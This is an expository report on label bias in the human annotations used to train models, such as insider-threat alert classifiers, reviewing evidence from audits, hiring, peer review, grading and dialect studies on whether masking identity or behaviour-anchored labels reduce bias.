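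In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, wrote to a senator that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In September, the IRS (2023) reported that it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and promised to test two new ways of choosing cases. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (TIGTA, 2025), by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that new audits of people claiming the credit had fallen by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. Halving the number of audits reduces the burden on Black claimants but does not necessarily change their share of audits. The IRS did not yet have results on that share and had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

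### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes later events show who was right. The company might learn that a transfer an analyst dismissed was a theft when the files turn up at a competitor. This evidence does not depend on any analyst's opinion, but it is usually missing for many cases, and the missing cases are not random. Lenders notes that people who are refused a loan can never prove that they would have repaid it. Similarly, if the company cuts off an employee's access after an escalation, nobody will find out what that employee would have done. And if stolen files never surface, the theft will look like a harmless transfer.

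School exams are an exception, because every student in a course gets a result. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, used this to build a dataset with two labels for each student, one fair and one biased. They published the full study in 2023, and the thesis includes it. The fair label records whether the student passed. The biased label comes from participants who each read descriptions of eight students, including details such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the students and guessed their grades. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school.

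The researchers turned these guesses into pass or fail labels in more than one way. To test models, they labelled the two lowest-ranked students in each group of eight "fail" and the two highest "pass", and kept the real results for the other four. The dataset has 428 girls and 428 boys, and about 84% of the girls and 81% of the boys really passed.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed, but labelled "fail" | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
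| Really failed, but labelled "pass" | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

Some of this gap came from stereotypes about habits. Among heavy drinkers, girls were wrongly labelled as failing slightly more often than boys (37% compared with 34%). But far more boys than girls drank heavily, so boys received most of these wrong labels. Swapping only the students' sex would have missed this part of the gap.

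Lenders and Calders then trained models on the biased labels, with and without fairness methods, and scored the models against both the biased labels and the real results. Two methods looked effective on the biased labels and brought the predicted pass rates of boys and girls closer together. One, called massaging, changes some labels before training, and the other repeatedly adjusts how much each example counts. But models trained with these methods were less accurate on the real results than models with no correction. They passed more boys without reliably choosing the boys who deserved to pass, which Lenders calls "window dressing". A method that compares each student with similar students of the other sex did better, at least when combined with a simple model.

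This is only one dataset, and the researchers deliberately encouraged some of the bias in it. Still, it shows that biased test labels can make a poor remedy look good. Later papers have used the data, including *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used it to test a different correction and again found that scoring on the biased labels made its comparison methods look better than they were.

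### Disagreement with a confident model

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tried to detect label bias without knowing the correct labels. They studied images in which annotators had outlined an object, such as a face or a mark on the skin, labelling every pixel "object" or "background".

The researchers split the images into five parts, trained a model on four and had it predict the labels in the fifth. They repeated this until every image had predictions from a model that had not been trained on it. For each of the two labels, they set a confidence threshold equal to the model's average probability for that label across the pixels where annotators had used it. They flagged a pixel as a suspected error if the model confidently chose one label and the annotator had chosen the other.

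For each image, they divided the number of suspected errors by the area that either the annotator or the model had marked as object. Averaging these rates within each group showed which groups had the highest rates of suspected errors. They also compared pixels that annotators seemed to have wrongly included with those they seemed to have missed, to see whether the outlines were too large or too small.

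They tested the method on 30,000 photographs of faces by shrinking the outlines on some of the women's faces. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no shrinking to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the women's outlines and 15.0% when they shrank half. For men it stayed around 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

An ordinary accuracy check against the given labels was misleading. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the model's accuracy gap between men and women seemed to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured against the correct outlines, the gap widened from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

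The new method worked less well when the researchers shrank every woman's outline, because the model learned to draw women's faces too small and its outlines no longer differed from the annotators'. The method would fail in the running example for a similar reason. A model that estimated the label probabilities perfectly would give A's ambiguous alerts a 60% chance of the label "breach". The threshold for confidence would be about 78% for "breach" and about 95% for "harmless", because most alerts are clear. The model would not be confident about any ambiguous alert, so the method would flag none of the analysts' 960 false accusations against A.

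#### Choosing the cleaner group

A higher rate of suspected errors in one group does not prove that its labels are worse. In a set of skin images to which the researchers had added no bias, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for people with darker skin and 13.9% for people with lighter skin. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the marks may have been harder for the model to detect.

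This matters because Parikh and colleagues also use one group's labels to correct the other's. Their model learns how annotators outlined each group and applies the style of the cleaner group to everyone. When half of the women's outlines were too small, using the men's style reduced the true accuracy gap from 5.5 points to 0.5. When all of them were too small, it reduced the gap from 21.0 points to about 9. But if someone mistakenly chose the women's style, the model would tend to draw everyone's face too small. The researchers also tried selecting the cleaner group automatically, based on which group's labels the model learned more easily at first. They warn that this group may just have easier images, and recommend having experts check the choice.

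The company would face the same problem. Treating B's labels as cleaner assumes that analysts are too harsh on A. If they are instead too lenient on B, the correction would teach the model to miss breaches in both departments.

### An audit for the company

The company could test its analysts' labels for bias with two experiments. Both should use a random sample of alerts whose recorded behaviour is ambiguous, including alerts that nobody opened.

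The first experiment tests whether the department's name affects the label. The company prepares two versions of each alert, one from A and one from B, and changes any other details that would reveal the department. Each analyst gets an equal mix of A and B versions but never sees the same alert twice. The company mixes these alerts into the normal queue and makes sure the resulting dispositions have no consequences for any employee.

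The second experiment estimates the real breach rates. Investigators from outside the team, who know neither the department nor the original disposition, examine a random sample from each department equally thoroughly. For instance, they ask the owner of the files whether the employee had permission to copy them.

| Does the name change the label? | Does A really have more breaches? | Most likely explanation |
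|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Label bias |
| Yes | Yes | Analysts know about a real difference, but may exaggerate it |
| No | No | Analysts react to something else that differs between departments, such as late logins |
| No | Yes | The labels mostly reflect a real difference |

A standard formula gives the approximate number of alerts needed for each version in the first experiment, or for each department in the second:

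n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the company wants to tell apart. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

For a gap of 60% against 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.16, or about 20 alerts per version. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, so 30 would be safer. For a gap of 25% against 20%, it gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090. This second gap is one eighth as large but needs more than 50 times as many alerts. Relabelling that many is possible, but thoroughly investigating 1,090 alerts from each department would mean examining more than half of all their ambiguous alerts.

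These figures assume that the alerts are independent. Several alerts about one employee usually have similar answers, so the company should sample only one per person or expect to need more alerts. It should also be careful about declaring its analysts unbiased after a small audit. If it used 30 alerts per version and analysts labelled 20% of both versions "breach", the real gap could still be up to about 20 percentage points in either direction.

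## Does it help to hide identity from the labeller?

If an audit shows that a department's name changes analysts' labels, the company could stop showing them the name. An analyst who doesn't know that an alert comes from department A cannot judge it by A's reputation. INSA recommends masking identities at first. The advice is plausible, but INSA did not test it, and it notes that masking often requires investment in software.

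Hiding the department achieves little if analysts can guess it. In the running example, a late-login pattern appears in 90% of A's ambiguous alerts and 10% of B's. Suppose the analysts can no longer see the department but associate late logins with A. They mark 60% of the ambiguous alerts with the pattern as breaches, and 20% of those without it. They therefore mark 56% of A's ambiguous alerts as breaches (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20) and 24% of B's. Hiding the department's name reduces the gap only from 40 percentage points to 32.

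### Reviewing papers without the authors' names

Academic conferences can test masking by giving the same paper to some reviewers with the authors' names and to others without. The famous-author experiment did this with a single paper. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, tested masking on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and employers, and assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group.

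The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality. They then modelled the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would give the paper a positive score:

odds = e^(−1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.74 × top company + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + smaller terms)

"Top company" is 1 if any author worked for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, and 0 otherwise. The other two features work the same way. For a paper of average quality with none of the listed features, the formula gives about a 14% chance of a positive score. An author at a top company raises that to 25%. Papers with a female author had lower odds of a positive score than similar papers without one, but the difference could be due to chance.

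The blind scores measured quality only roughly, since the correlation between two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. If papers from top companies were better on average, the blind scores would not fully reflect this, and reviewers who saw the names could appear biased only because they recognised good papers. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

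Names also influenced which papers reviewers bid to review before the conference assigned them. Reviewers who could see names made 22% fewer bids and favoured papers from top companies and universities. Analysts who choose alerts from a queue could be equally selective, so masking should start before they choose. INSA's advice covers that stage, but it allows the name to appear once an analyst has decided to assess the alert. For training data, the name would need to stay hidden until the analyst has recorded a disposition.

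Other trials mostly had similar results. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports that a randomised trial by the British Ecological Society found less reviewer bias when authors were anonymous. *The present and future of peer review* cites a comparison of medical conference abstracts in which reviewers who saw names favoured prestigious institutions in English-speaking countries. But UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large field study at another conference whose results were "more complicated than many expect".

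Like the name swaps in the company's audit, these trials can show that names change verdicts, but not that blind verdicts are more accurate.

### Judging the evidence first

Masking can be temporary. Once Tomkins and colleagues had collected the scores, the conference showed the names to all the reviewers for the final discussion. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's print, and learns other relevant details of the case later, if at all. The early record makes it obvious if the examiner later reinterprets the crime scene print to fit the suspect's.

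Most of the fingerprint studies described earlier compared examiners who had certain case details with examiners who did not, so their mixed results concern whether to withhold information, rather than when to reveal it. Eickhoff's experiment with crowd workers tested order more directly. Useless details lowered accuracy when workers had to guess from them first, but not when the details came after the document. But judging the document first was no better than seeing everything at once. A department's reputation may also be harder to ignore than a meaningless number.

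The company could ask analysts to label each alert without the name, then reveal the name and let them change the label if they give a reason. It should keep both labels. If, after seeing the name, analysts mostly change "dismiss" to "escalate" for A and "escalate" to "dismiss" for senior staff, the company will have a running measure of organisational bias. This proposal is an extrapolation from reviewing and document labelling. The procedure could also make analysts stick to a first label even after learning something that ought to change it.

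### Anonymous CVs in France

Masking can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In 2006, France passed a law that required firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency, Pôle Emploi, started a voluntary trial instead, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*.

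J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, describes the design. The agency invited firms that had asked it to screen applicants, and 62% agreed to take part. For each job, the firm received at random either ordinary CVs or CVs without the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants. They counted people as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

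With ordinary CVs, the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates, but with anonymous CVs it was 13 points lower. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

This probably happened because masking removed useful context. Minority applicants in the trial more often had gaps in their employment history. Firms that knew an applicant's background gave these gaps less weight, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for such applicants to find work. Firms that saw only anonymous CVs could not make that allowance.

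The firms were also unusual because those that volunteered were already more likely to interview minority candidates than those that declined. Masking therefore mainly prevented sympathetic employers from making allowances. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out that a compulsory scheme, which would include less sympathetic firms, might have quite different results. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of this trial, so a compulsory scheme was never tested.

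Hiring trials suggest that the effect of masking depends on how much discrimination there is to begin with. *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, an IZA World of Labor review of trials in Europe, Canada and Australia, concludes that masking can give people fairer access to jobs but cannot prevent all discrimination. An earlier version warned that masking helps only where discrimination is high, and may only postpone it to a later stage of hiring. In the company, analysts who cannot see names could likewise pass fair labels to investigators who can see them and share the old suspicion.

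The company's analysts may also have good reasons to make allowances for some staff. For example, warehouse staff might share computers, so that their accounts often show activity after they have gone home. An analyst who knows that an alert comes from the warehouse can discount this activity, but one who doesn't may think a password has been stolen.

#### A study that withheld something else

Kelly's doctoral dissertation, *The Insider Threat to Cybersecurity* (2017), describes an experiment that withheld records of a person's behaviour rather than the person's identity, so it was not a test of masking. Kelly gave training cases to 48 volunteers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, all of whom had top-secret clearance and some training in insider threats. Half of them worked under what Kelly called high ignorance. They received four sources about the organisation, such as a log of everyone's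 emails, but not the four about the individual, such as the contents of that person's emails.

Losing those records had no significant effect on accuracy. But with only 24 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 35 percentage points, by the formula used for the company's audit. A result more relevant to masking is that Kelly's volunteers were right about 20 of the 24 cases that deserved an investigation, but only 14 of the 24 that did not. The difference could be luck in such a small sample. But if analysts do find it harder to clear people than to accuse them, the company should be especially careful not to mask facts that could explain an alert innocently.

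### When labellers needed to know the dialect

People who label social media posts usually see the text without its author, and this can itself cause bias. In African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use, "I saw his ass yesterday" is an ordinary way to say "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

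Sap and colleagues looked for the source of this difference in two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model that had learned from 60 million tweets with known locations which words are typical of African American neighbourhoods and which of white ones. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.36).

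The correlations do not prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection, for example, began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, which may have picked out unusually harsh tweets in one dialect.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets kept out of training.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: agreement with the labels | 94.3% | 87.5% |
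| Smaller collection: wrongly classified as "offensive", among tweets without that label | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: agreement with the labels | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: wrongly classified as "abusive", among tweets without that label | 26.0% | 4.5% |

In the smaller collection, the classifier agreed with the labels more often for African American English, even though it wrongly flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that workers had not called offensive. Both can be true only if workers labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets "offensive", which left few that the classifier could wrongly flag. A developer who checked only overall accuracy for each dialect would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African Americans.

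The classifiers repeated the pattern on new tweets. On average, the one trained on the smaller collection gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% chance of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. Sap and colleagues treat these gaps as bias because they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledge they did not test this.

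#### Telling workers about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 1,351 of the tweets. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was told to consider the author's likely race. Each group labelled every tweet five times. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

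| | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race clearly changed how many workers were offended themselves.

All three groups read the same words, so the added information must have changed the labels. But the experiment had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it cannot show that the milder labels were better. Some workers may have chosen milder labels because they did not want to seem prejudiced. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and a different group might have responded differently. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much of the change a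 model would learn.

Masking could not have solved this problem, because the workers saw no names and the dialect was in the text itself. Rewriting a tweet in standard English would hide the dialect, but workers would then be judging a different tweet.

Extra information won't help with every labeller either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on language and moderation, describes a 2022 study of annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Telling such a person that the author is probably Black could make the labels worse. The French trial suggests something similar, since knowing an applicant's background helped when the employer was sympathetic.

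The same review cites a 2019 study that trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them. In another study, a toxicity detector rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The detector scored the words but could not distinguish insults from banter among friends.

### Dialect in recent language models

Human judgements also shape chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. If annotators dislike a dialect, the reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers written in it.

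*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers used software to translate the questions and answers into African American English and checked whether the models still preferred the better answer. All 17 preferred it less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

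The models also gave higher scores to the original English than to the translations. This could be prejudice learned from annotators, or the translations may have read oddly. Speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher and two showed no clear difference. The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is therefore weaker than the first result suggests.

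Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found that reward models scored words unique to African American English above words unique to standard English, but when the words appeared in full answers, the preference depended on the model and the task. Newer language models, including GPT-5.5, still reasoned worse on questions in African American English. Yang found differences in how models handled the dialect at every stage from splitting text into pieces to final training, so annotators' preferences can explain only part of the gap.

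Yang also showed that a simple classifier could use the internal state of each of nine language models to identify whether a question was in African American or standard English at least 99% of the time. Deleting the author's name from training examples would therefore not hide this clue to their identity.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favoured standard English continuations, even when the preceding text was in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models were relatively positive about African Americans when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

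### The payroll clerk

The French employers and Sap's workers judged people more favourably when they knew more about them, whereas Tomkins's reviewers seem to have let prestige sway them. The difference is that a person's identity can change what an employment gap or a turn of phrase means, but an author's employer does not change a paper's content.

The company should show the analyst any detail needed to understand what the employee did, and withhold details that only affect how ready the analyst is to believe the worst, or the best, of the employee.

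Opening 200 payroll files would be alarming for most employees but may be routine for a payroll clerk, so an analyst who cannot see the person's job cannot judge the resulting alert properly. Suppose there are 1,000 such alerts, 900 triggered by payroll clerks and 100 by other staff. Nine of the clerks' alerts are real breaches, as are 80 of the others.

| What the analyst sees and does | Breaches dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
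|---|---|---|
| No job shown, dismisses everything | 89 | 0 |
| No job shown, escalates everything | 0 | 911 |
| Job shown, escalates only staff outside payroll | 9 | 20 |

Showing analysts the person's job prevents most of the errors, but the nine remaining breaches are a reason not to rely on it alone. A payroll clerk has no more right than anyone else to look up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity. If analysts stop looking once they see "payroll", the model will learn to classify payroll clerks' activity as legitimate whatever they do.

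Replacing the job title with the facts that make it relevant would be better. The analyst could see that these files are part of the employee's normal duties, that a payroll run was due that day, and that the run covered 180 of the 200 files. The analyst would then have a reason to ask about the other 20. The employee's name, seniority and past alerts, and colleagues' opinions of the payroll team, would stay hidden.

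A department's true record of breaches is a harder case, because it is informative even though it doesn't show what this employee did. It should still be hidden during labelling. If department A's employees really do commit more breaches, analysts who judge each alert on its facts will mark more of A's alerts as breaches. If they also require less evidence because of A's record, the labels will count the record twice, and a model trained on them will overestimate the difference between departments. A manager can still use an accurate record separately to decide how many of A's alerts to investigate.

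Sometimes the context reveals the identity. If only one team handles payroll, describing payroll work as "part of the employee's normal duties" reveals the department, and masking cannot hide the department without also hiding the innocent explanation. The company should then show analysts the information and check for bias in another way, such as having outside investigators re-examine a random sample of the payroll team's alerts. It should also store each alert's department where auditors can see it but analysts cannot, because otherwise nobody could check whether masking had narrowed the gap.

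## Does it help to tie labels to observable behaviour?

An analyst who can't see an employee's department still has to answer the question "Is this transfer suspicious?" The answer is a general impression, so two analysts can disagree without either getting a fact wrong. A behaviour-anchored label must instead follow from listed facts about what someone did, each of which a second person can check.

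### One alert, labelled twice

The employee in the distrusted department copied 300 files to a memory stick at 7.40 pm. Suppose the manager's email asked for "the client folder", which holds 260 of those files. The other 40 are price lists that only some staff may copy.

An analyst working in the usual way sees the department, the hour and the severity score of 8, reads the email, and records "escalate" with the note "late copy, took more than he was asked for". The note is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it how much the department's reputation influenced the decision.

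To get a behaviour-anchored label, the company first defines a breach, for example as moving restricted files out of its control without permission. It then turns the definition into factual questions and specifies where analysts must look for each answer. Otherwise, analysts could record "no permission found" after a thorough search for one employee and a quick glance for another.

| Question | Where to look | Answer for this alert |
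|---|---|---|
| Were any of the files restricted? | Document register | Yes, 40 of the 300 |
| Did restricted files leave the company's control? | Device register | Yes, the memory stick is the employee's own |
| Did the employee lack permission to copy them? | Access requests, then email, then the manager | Cannot tell. The email does not cover the 40 files, and the manager is on leave |

Before anyone opens an alert, the company also sets the rule for combining the answers. If all three answers are "yes", the label is "breach". If any answer is "no", the label is "no breach", even if other answers are missing, because nobody needs to track down the manager if none of the files was restricted. Any other combination gives "cannot tell".

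The analyst therefore labels this alert "cannot tell". If the manager later says he asked for the price lists by phone, the label becomes "no breach", and if he says he did not, it becomes "breach". The department, the hour and the severity score are not on the list, so they can change the label only by affecting how the analyst answers the questions.

The company still has to act while the manager is away, so the analyst may reasonably escalate the alert to have someone secure the files. The company should store this precaution separately from the label, because a model trained on it would learn to escalate similar alerts even though nobody knew whether this one was a breach.

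"Cannot tell" labels also need careful handling in training. Suppose a company has 100 alerts about junior staff and 100 about directors, all involving restricted files that left the company, and 20 people in each group lacked permission. Analysts establish whether there was permission in 90% of the junior cases but only 50% of the directors' cases, because they hesitate to question directors. If the company counts the unresolved cases as harmless, the breach rate appears to be 18% for junior staff and 10% for directors. If it leaves them out, both rates are 20%, provided the unresolved cases resemble the others. Directors with something to hide may be slower to answer, so the company should also investigate a random sample of the unresolved cases.

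INSA recommends similar precautions, including a written labelling procedure that managers review every year and having several people regularly audit the labels. It does not say how much these precautions help.

### Teachers with a vague scale and a clear one

One of the closest tests of whether clearer criteria reduce bias comes from schools. In *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, Quinn (2020) asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short piece of writing, supposedly a second-grade boy's account of his weekend. The two versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, who was called Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one (Quinn, *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Education Next).

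Each teacher graded the writing twice. The first scale had seven levels, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", and did not define them. The second was a rubric, which described what work at each of its four levels looks like. It covered only how well the writer recounted an event.

| | Connor version | Dashawn version |
|---|---|---|
| Vague scale: at grade level or above | 35% | 30% |
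| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail, or better | About 37% | About 37% |

The gap was 4.7 percentage points (before rounding) on the vague scale and essentially zero on the rubric. This fits the idea that a stereotype has more influence when the grader has to decide what the grade means.

Both gaps are imprecise, however. If about half of the teachers saw each version, each gap has a margin of error of roughly five points. The true gap could be from almost nothing to nine points on the vague scale, and up to about five points in either direction on the rubric. So the rubric may have reduced the bias without removing it.

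Other differences between the scales could also have mattered. All the teachers used the vague scale first, and Education Next acknowledges that having seven levels on one scale and four on the other may have affected how much bias appeared. Teachers using the rubric also judged a narrower aspect of the writing. A teacher might expect a Black child to write below grade level in general but have no expectation about how he would describe a weekend. A narrower rubric could therefore make grades more even by leaving out something that matters, such as spelling or organisation.

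Neither of Quinn's two measures of teachers' attitudes was related to the gap in grades. One was a timed test of how readily teachers associated white or Black students with competence, which gave 675 valid results. The other asked how warmly they felt towards each group. This could mean that a company would gain more from changing the labelling form than from looking for unprejudiced analysts. But researchers dispute how well such timed tests measure an individual's attitudes, and the sample may have been too small to reveal a connection.

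### A rubric did not protect against reputation

A child's name is a weak hint compared with what an analyst may know about a colleague. In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance in Standards-Based Grading*, Reibel (2022) tested a stronger hint, a positive or negative profile of the student as a learner. 219 white teachers used a four-point rubric to grade the same essay, by a student called either Jake or Jamal. Some saw only the name, while others also read a profile.

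The name made no clear difference, as in Quinn's experiment, but the profile did. The average grade was 2.93 with a positive profile, 2.52 with no profile and 2.43 with a negative one. The dissertation also gives an overall average of 2.37, which is lower than all three, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The effect has the same direction in the dissertation's statistical model, where the odds of a higher grade were about 3.7 times as great with a positive profile as with a negative one.

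Most of that difference came from the positive profile. Teachers who read a negative profile did not give clearly lower grades than those who saw only a name. If analysts behave similarly, they could excuse a well-regarded employee even when using a rubric.

The teachers also judged three separate parts of the essay. A positive profile multiplied the odds of a better result by about 1.8 for the thesis, 2.0 for the use of evidence and 3.5 for "sophistication". Sophistication is arguably the hardest of these for a second person to check, so the order is consistent with vague criteria allowing more bias. With so few teachers, though, the differences could be due to chance.

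Every group in Reibel's experiment graded with a rubric, so the experiment cannot show whether the rubric weakened the profile's influence. It does show that a form with criteria and levels is not enough to keep reputation from influencing grades. The company's question about permission is safer than one about "sophistication" because an access request either exists or does not. A question such as "Was the amount of copying excessive?" would be no better than the essay rubric.

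### Choosing the criteria before seeing the person

Fixing the rule in advance is meant to stop analysts from changing what counts as evidence from case to case. Without a fixed rule, an analyst might treat a missing access request as decisive when the alert concerns the distrusted department but as a formality when it concerns a director.

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported this kind of shift in 2005. Participants in their experiments favoured men for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. They decided that the job required whatever strengths the man had, rather than describing the men as having more of any particular strength. When participants had to commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

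The samples were small, and Uhlmann later took part in a much larger replication that found nearly the opposite. Male evaluators slightly favoured women for police chief, female evaluators had no consistent preference, and the applicant's sex had no overall effect on which criteria people considered important. Of 194 researchers who predicted the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

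Attitudes may have changed in the intervening 15 years, or some participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment, since those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women. The replication repeated the test of shifting criteria but not the test of commitment, so it does not overturn the original finding that commitment removes discrimination in hiring. However, that finding rests on small samples and on a bias that the replication did not reproduce.

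Later research on childcare better supports committing to a standard in advance. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about scientific studies that compared day care with care at home. They tended to approve of a study's method if the result agreed with what they already believed. This tendency disappeared when they had to say beforehand which method they considered more valid. The experiment was large, and the researchers registered their prediction in advance. It concerned beliefs about evidence rather than suspicion of a person, but an analyst who decides whether an email counts as permission faces a similar temptation.

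### People report more facts when they are not judging anyone

People may answer a question about facts differently from a question about a rule, even when the rule depends entirely on those facts. This is the main complication in tying labels to observable behaviour. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested for this difference with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

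The researchers invented a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in a block of flats, and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the meal policy and large size in the dog rule. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments.

Twenty workers who did not know there was a rule then answered factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large. If a worker reported any of the three features, the researchers recorded a violation. Another twenty workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.

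The factual questions produced more violations than the other procedure under all four codes, although the two would produce about the same number if people simply noticed facts and applied the rule. The average difference was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

The effect varied greatly between items. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8% of the pictures, and on 63.3% of those where workers had disagreed most about the facts. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%. At the researchers' cutoff, chance alone could produce significant differences on up to about 5% of items, so the result for individual comments is weak even though the average difference was clear.

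For 11 of the 12 features, workers judging the rule were less likely to say the feature was present than workers who were only describing. The two groups therefore differed in the facts they reported, not just in how leniently they treated them. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging a rule give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can hurt someone.

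The researchers also checked several other explanations. They told some workers the setting, such as an office or school, before asking the factual questions about the clothes, but these workers' answers still differed from those of workers who judged the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule made no significant difference, and neither did the order in which workers gave the verdict and the features.

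#### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the direct verdicts as the correct answers. Under all four codes, models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. On average, switching to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data.

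This comparison favours the models trained on direct verdicts, because the test labels were also direct verdicts. Testing against direct verdicts is reasonable for a dress code, where a violation is arguably whatever people who understand the code would call one, but it is less obviously right for theft. If an employee copied restricted files without permission, an analyst's reluctance to accuse them does not make the copying authorised, and the direct verdict may be wrong.

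Leniency can also be unequal. The experiment used meals and dogs, which had no reputation with the labellers, so it could not show whether people are more lenient towards those they trust. In the company, analysts might well be more lenient towards directors than towards department A. If so, factual questions could produce labels that are harsher overall but more even.

The running example shows the trade-off. Suppose factual questions made the labels on ambiguous alerts 15 percentage points too harsh in both departments.

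| Ambiguous alerts | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches | 400 of 2,000 | 400 of 2,000 |
| Labelled "breach" by general impression | 1,200 | 400 |
| Labelled "breach" from factual questions | 700 | 700 |

Employees in A would be much better off and those in B worse off. A model trained on the new labels would overestimate the risk of ambiguous alerts, but knowing the department would not help it predict those labels. The company could also correct a uniform error fairly easily, by investigating a random sample and scaling down the estimates. With the old labels, it would first have to find out which department the analysts had misjudged.

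The extra harshness may differ between groups. In a preliminary analysis of the forum comments, the model trained on factual labels predicted more violations than the other model, by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women. The difference between men and women is small, but it is a reason for the company to measure the error in each department separately.

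Balagopalan and colleagues argue that using factual labels will not remove bias from automated decisions. They recommend collecting direct judgements in conditions designed to limit bias, which they admit is expensive. Masking the employee's name would be one such condition. Their evidence is a strong reason not to assume that factual labels can replace verdicts, but they did not compare the two methods using labellers who were prejudiced against a group, which is the problem the company faces.

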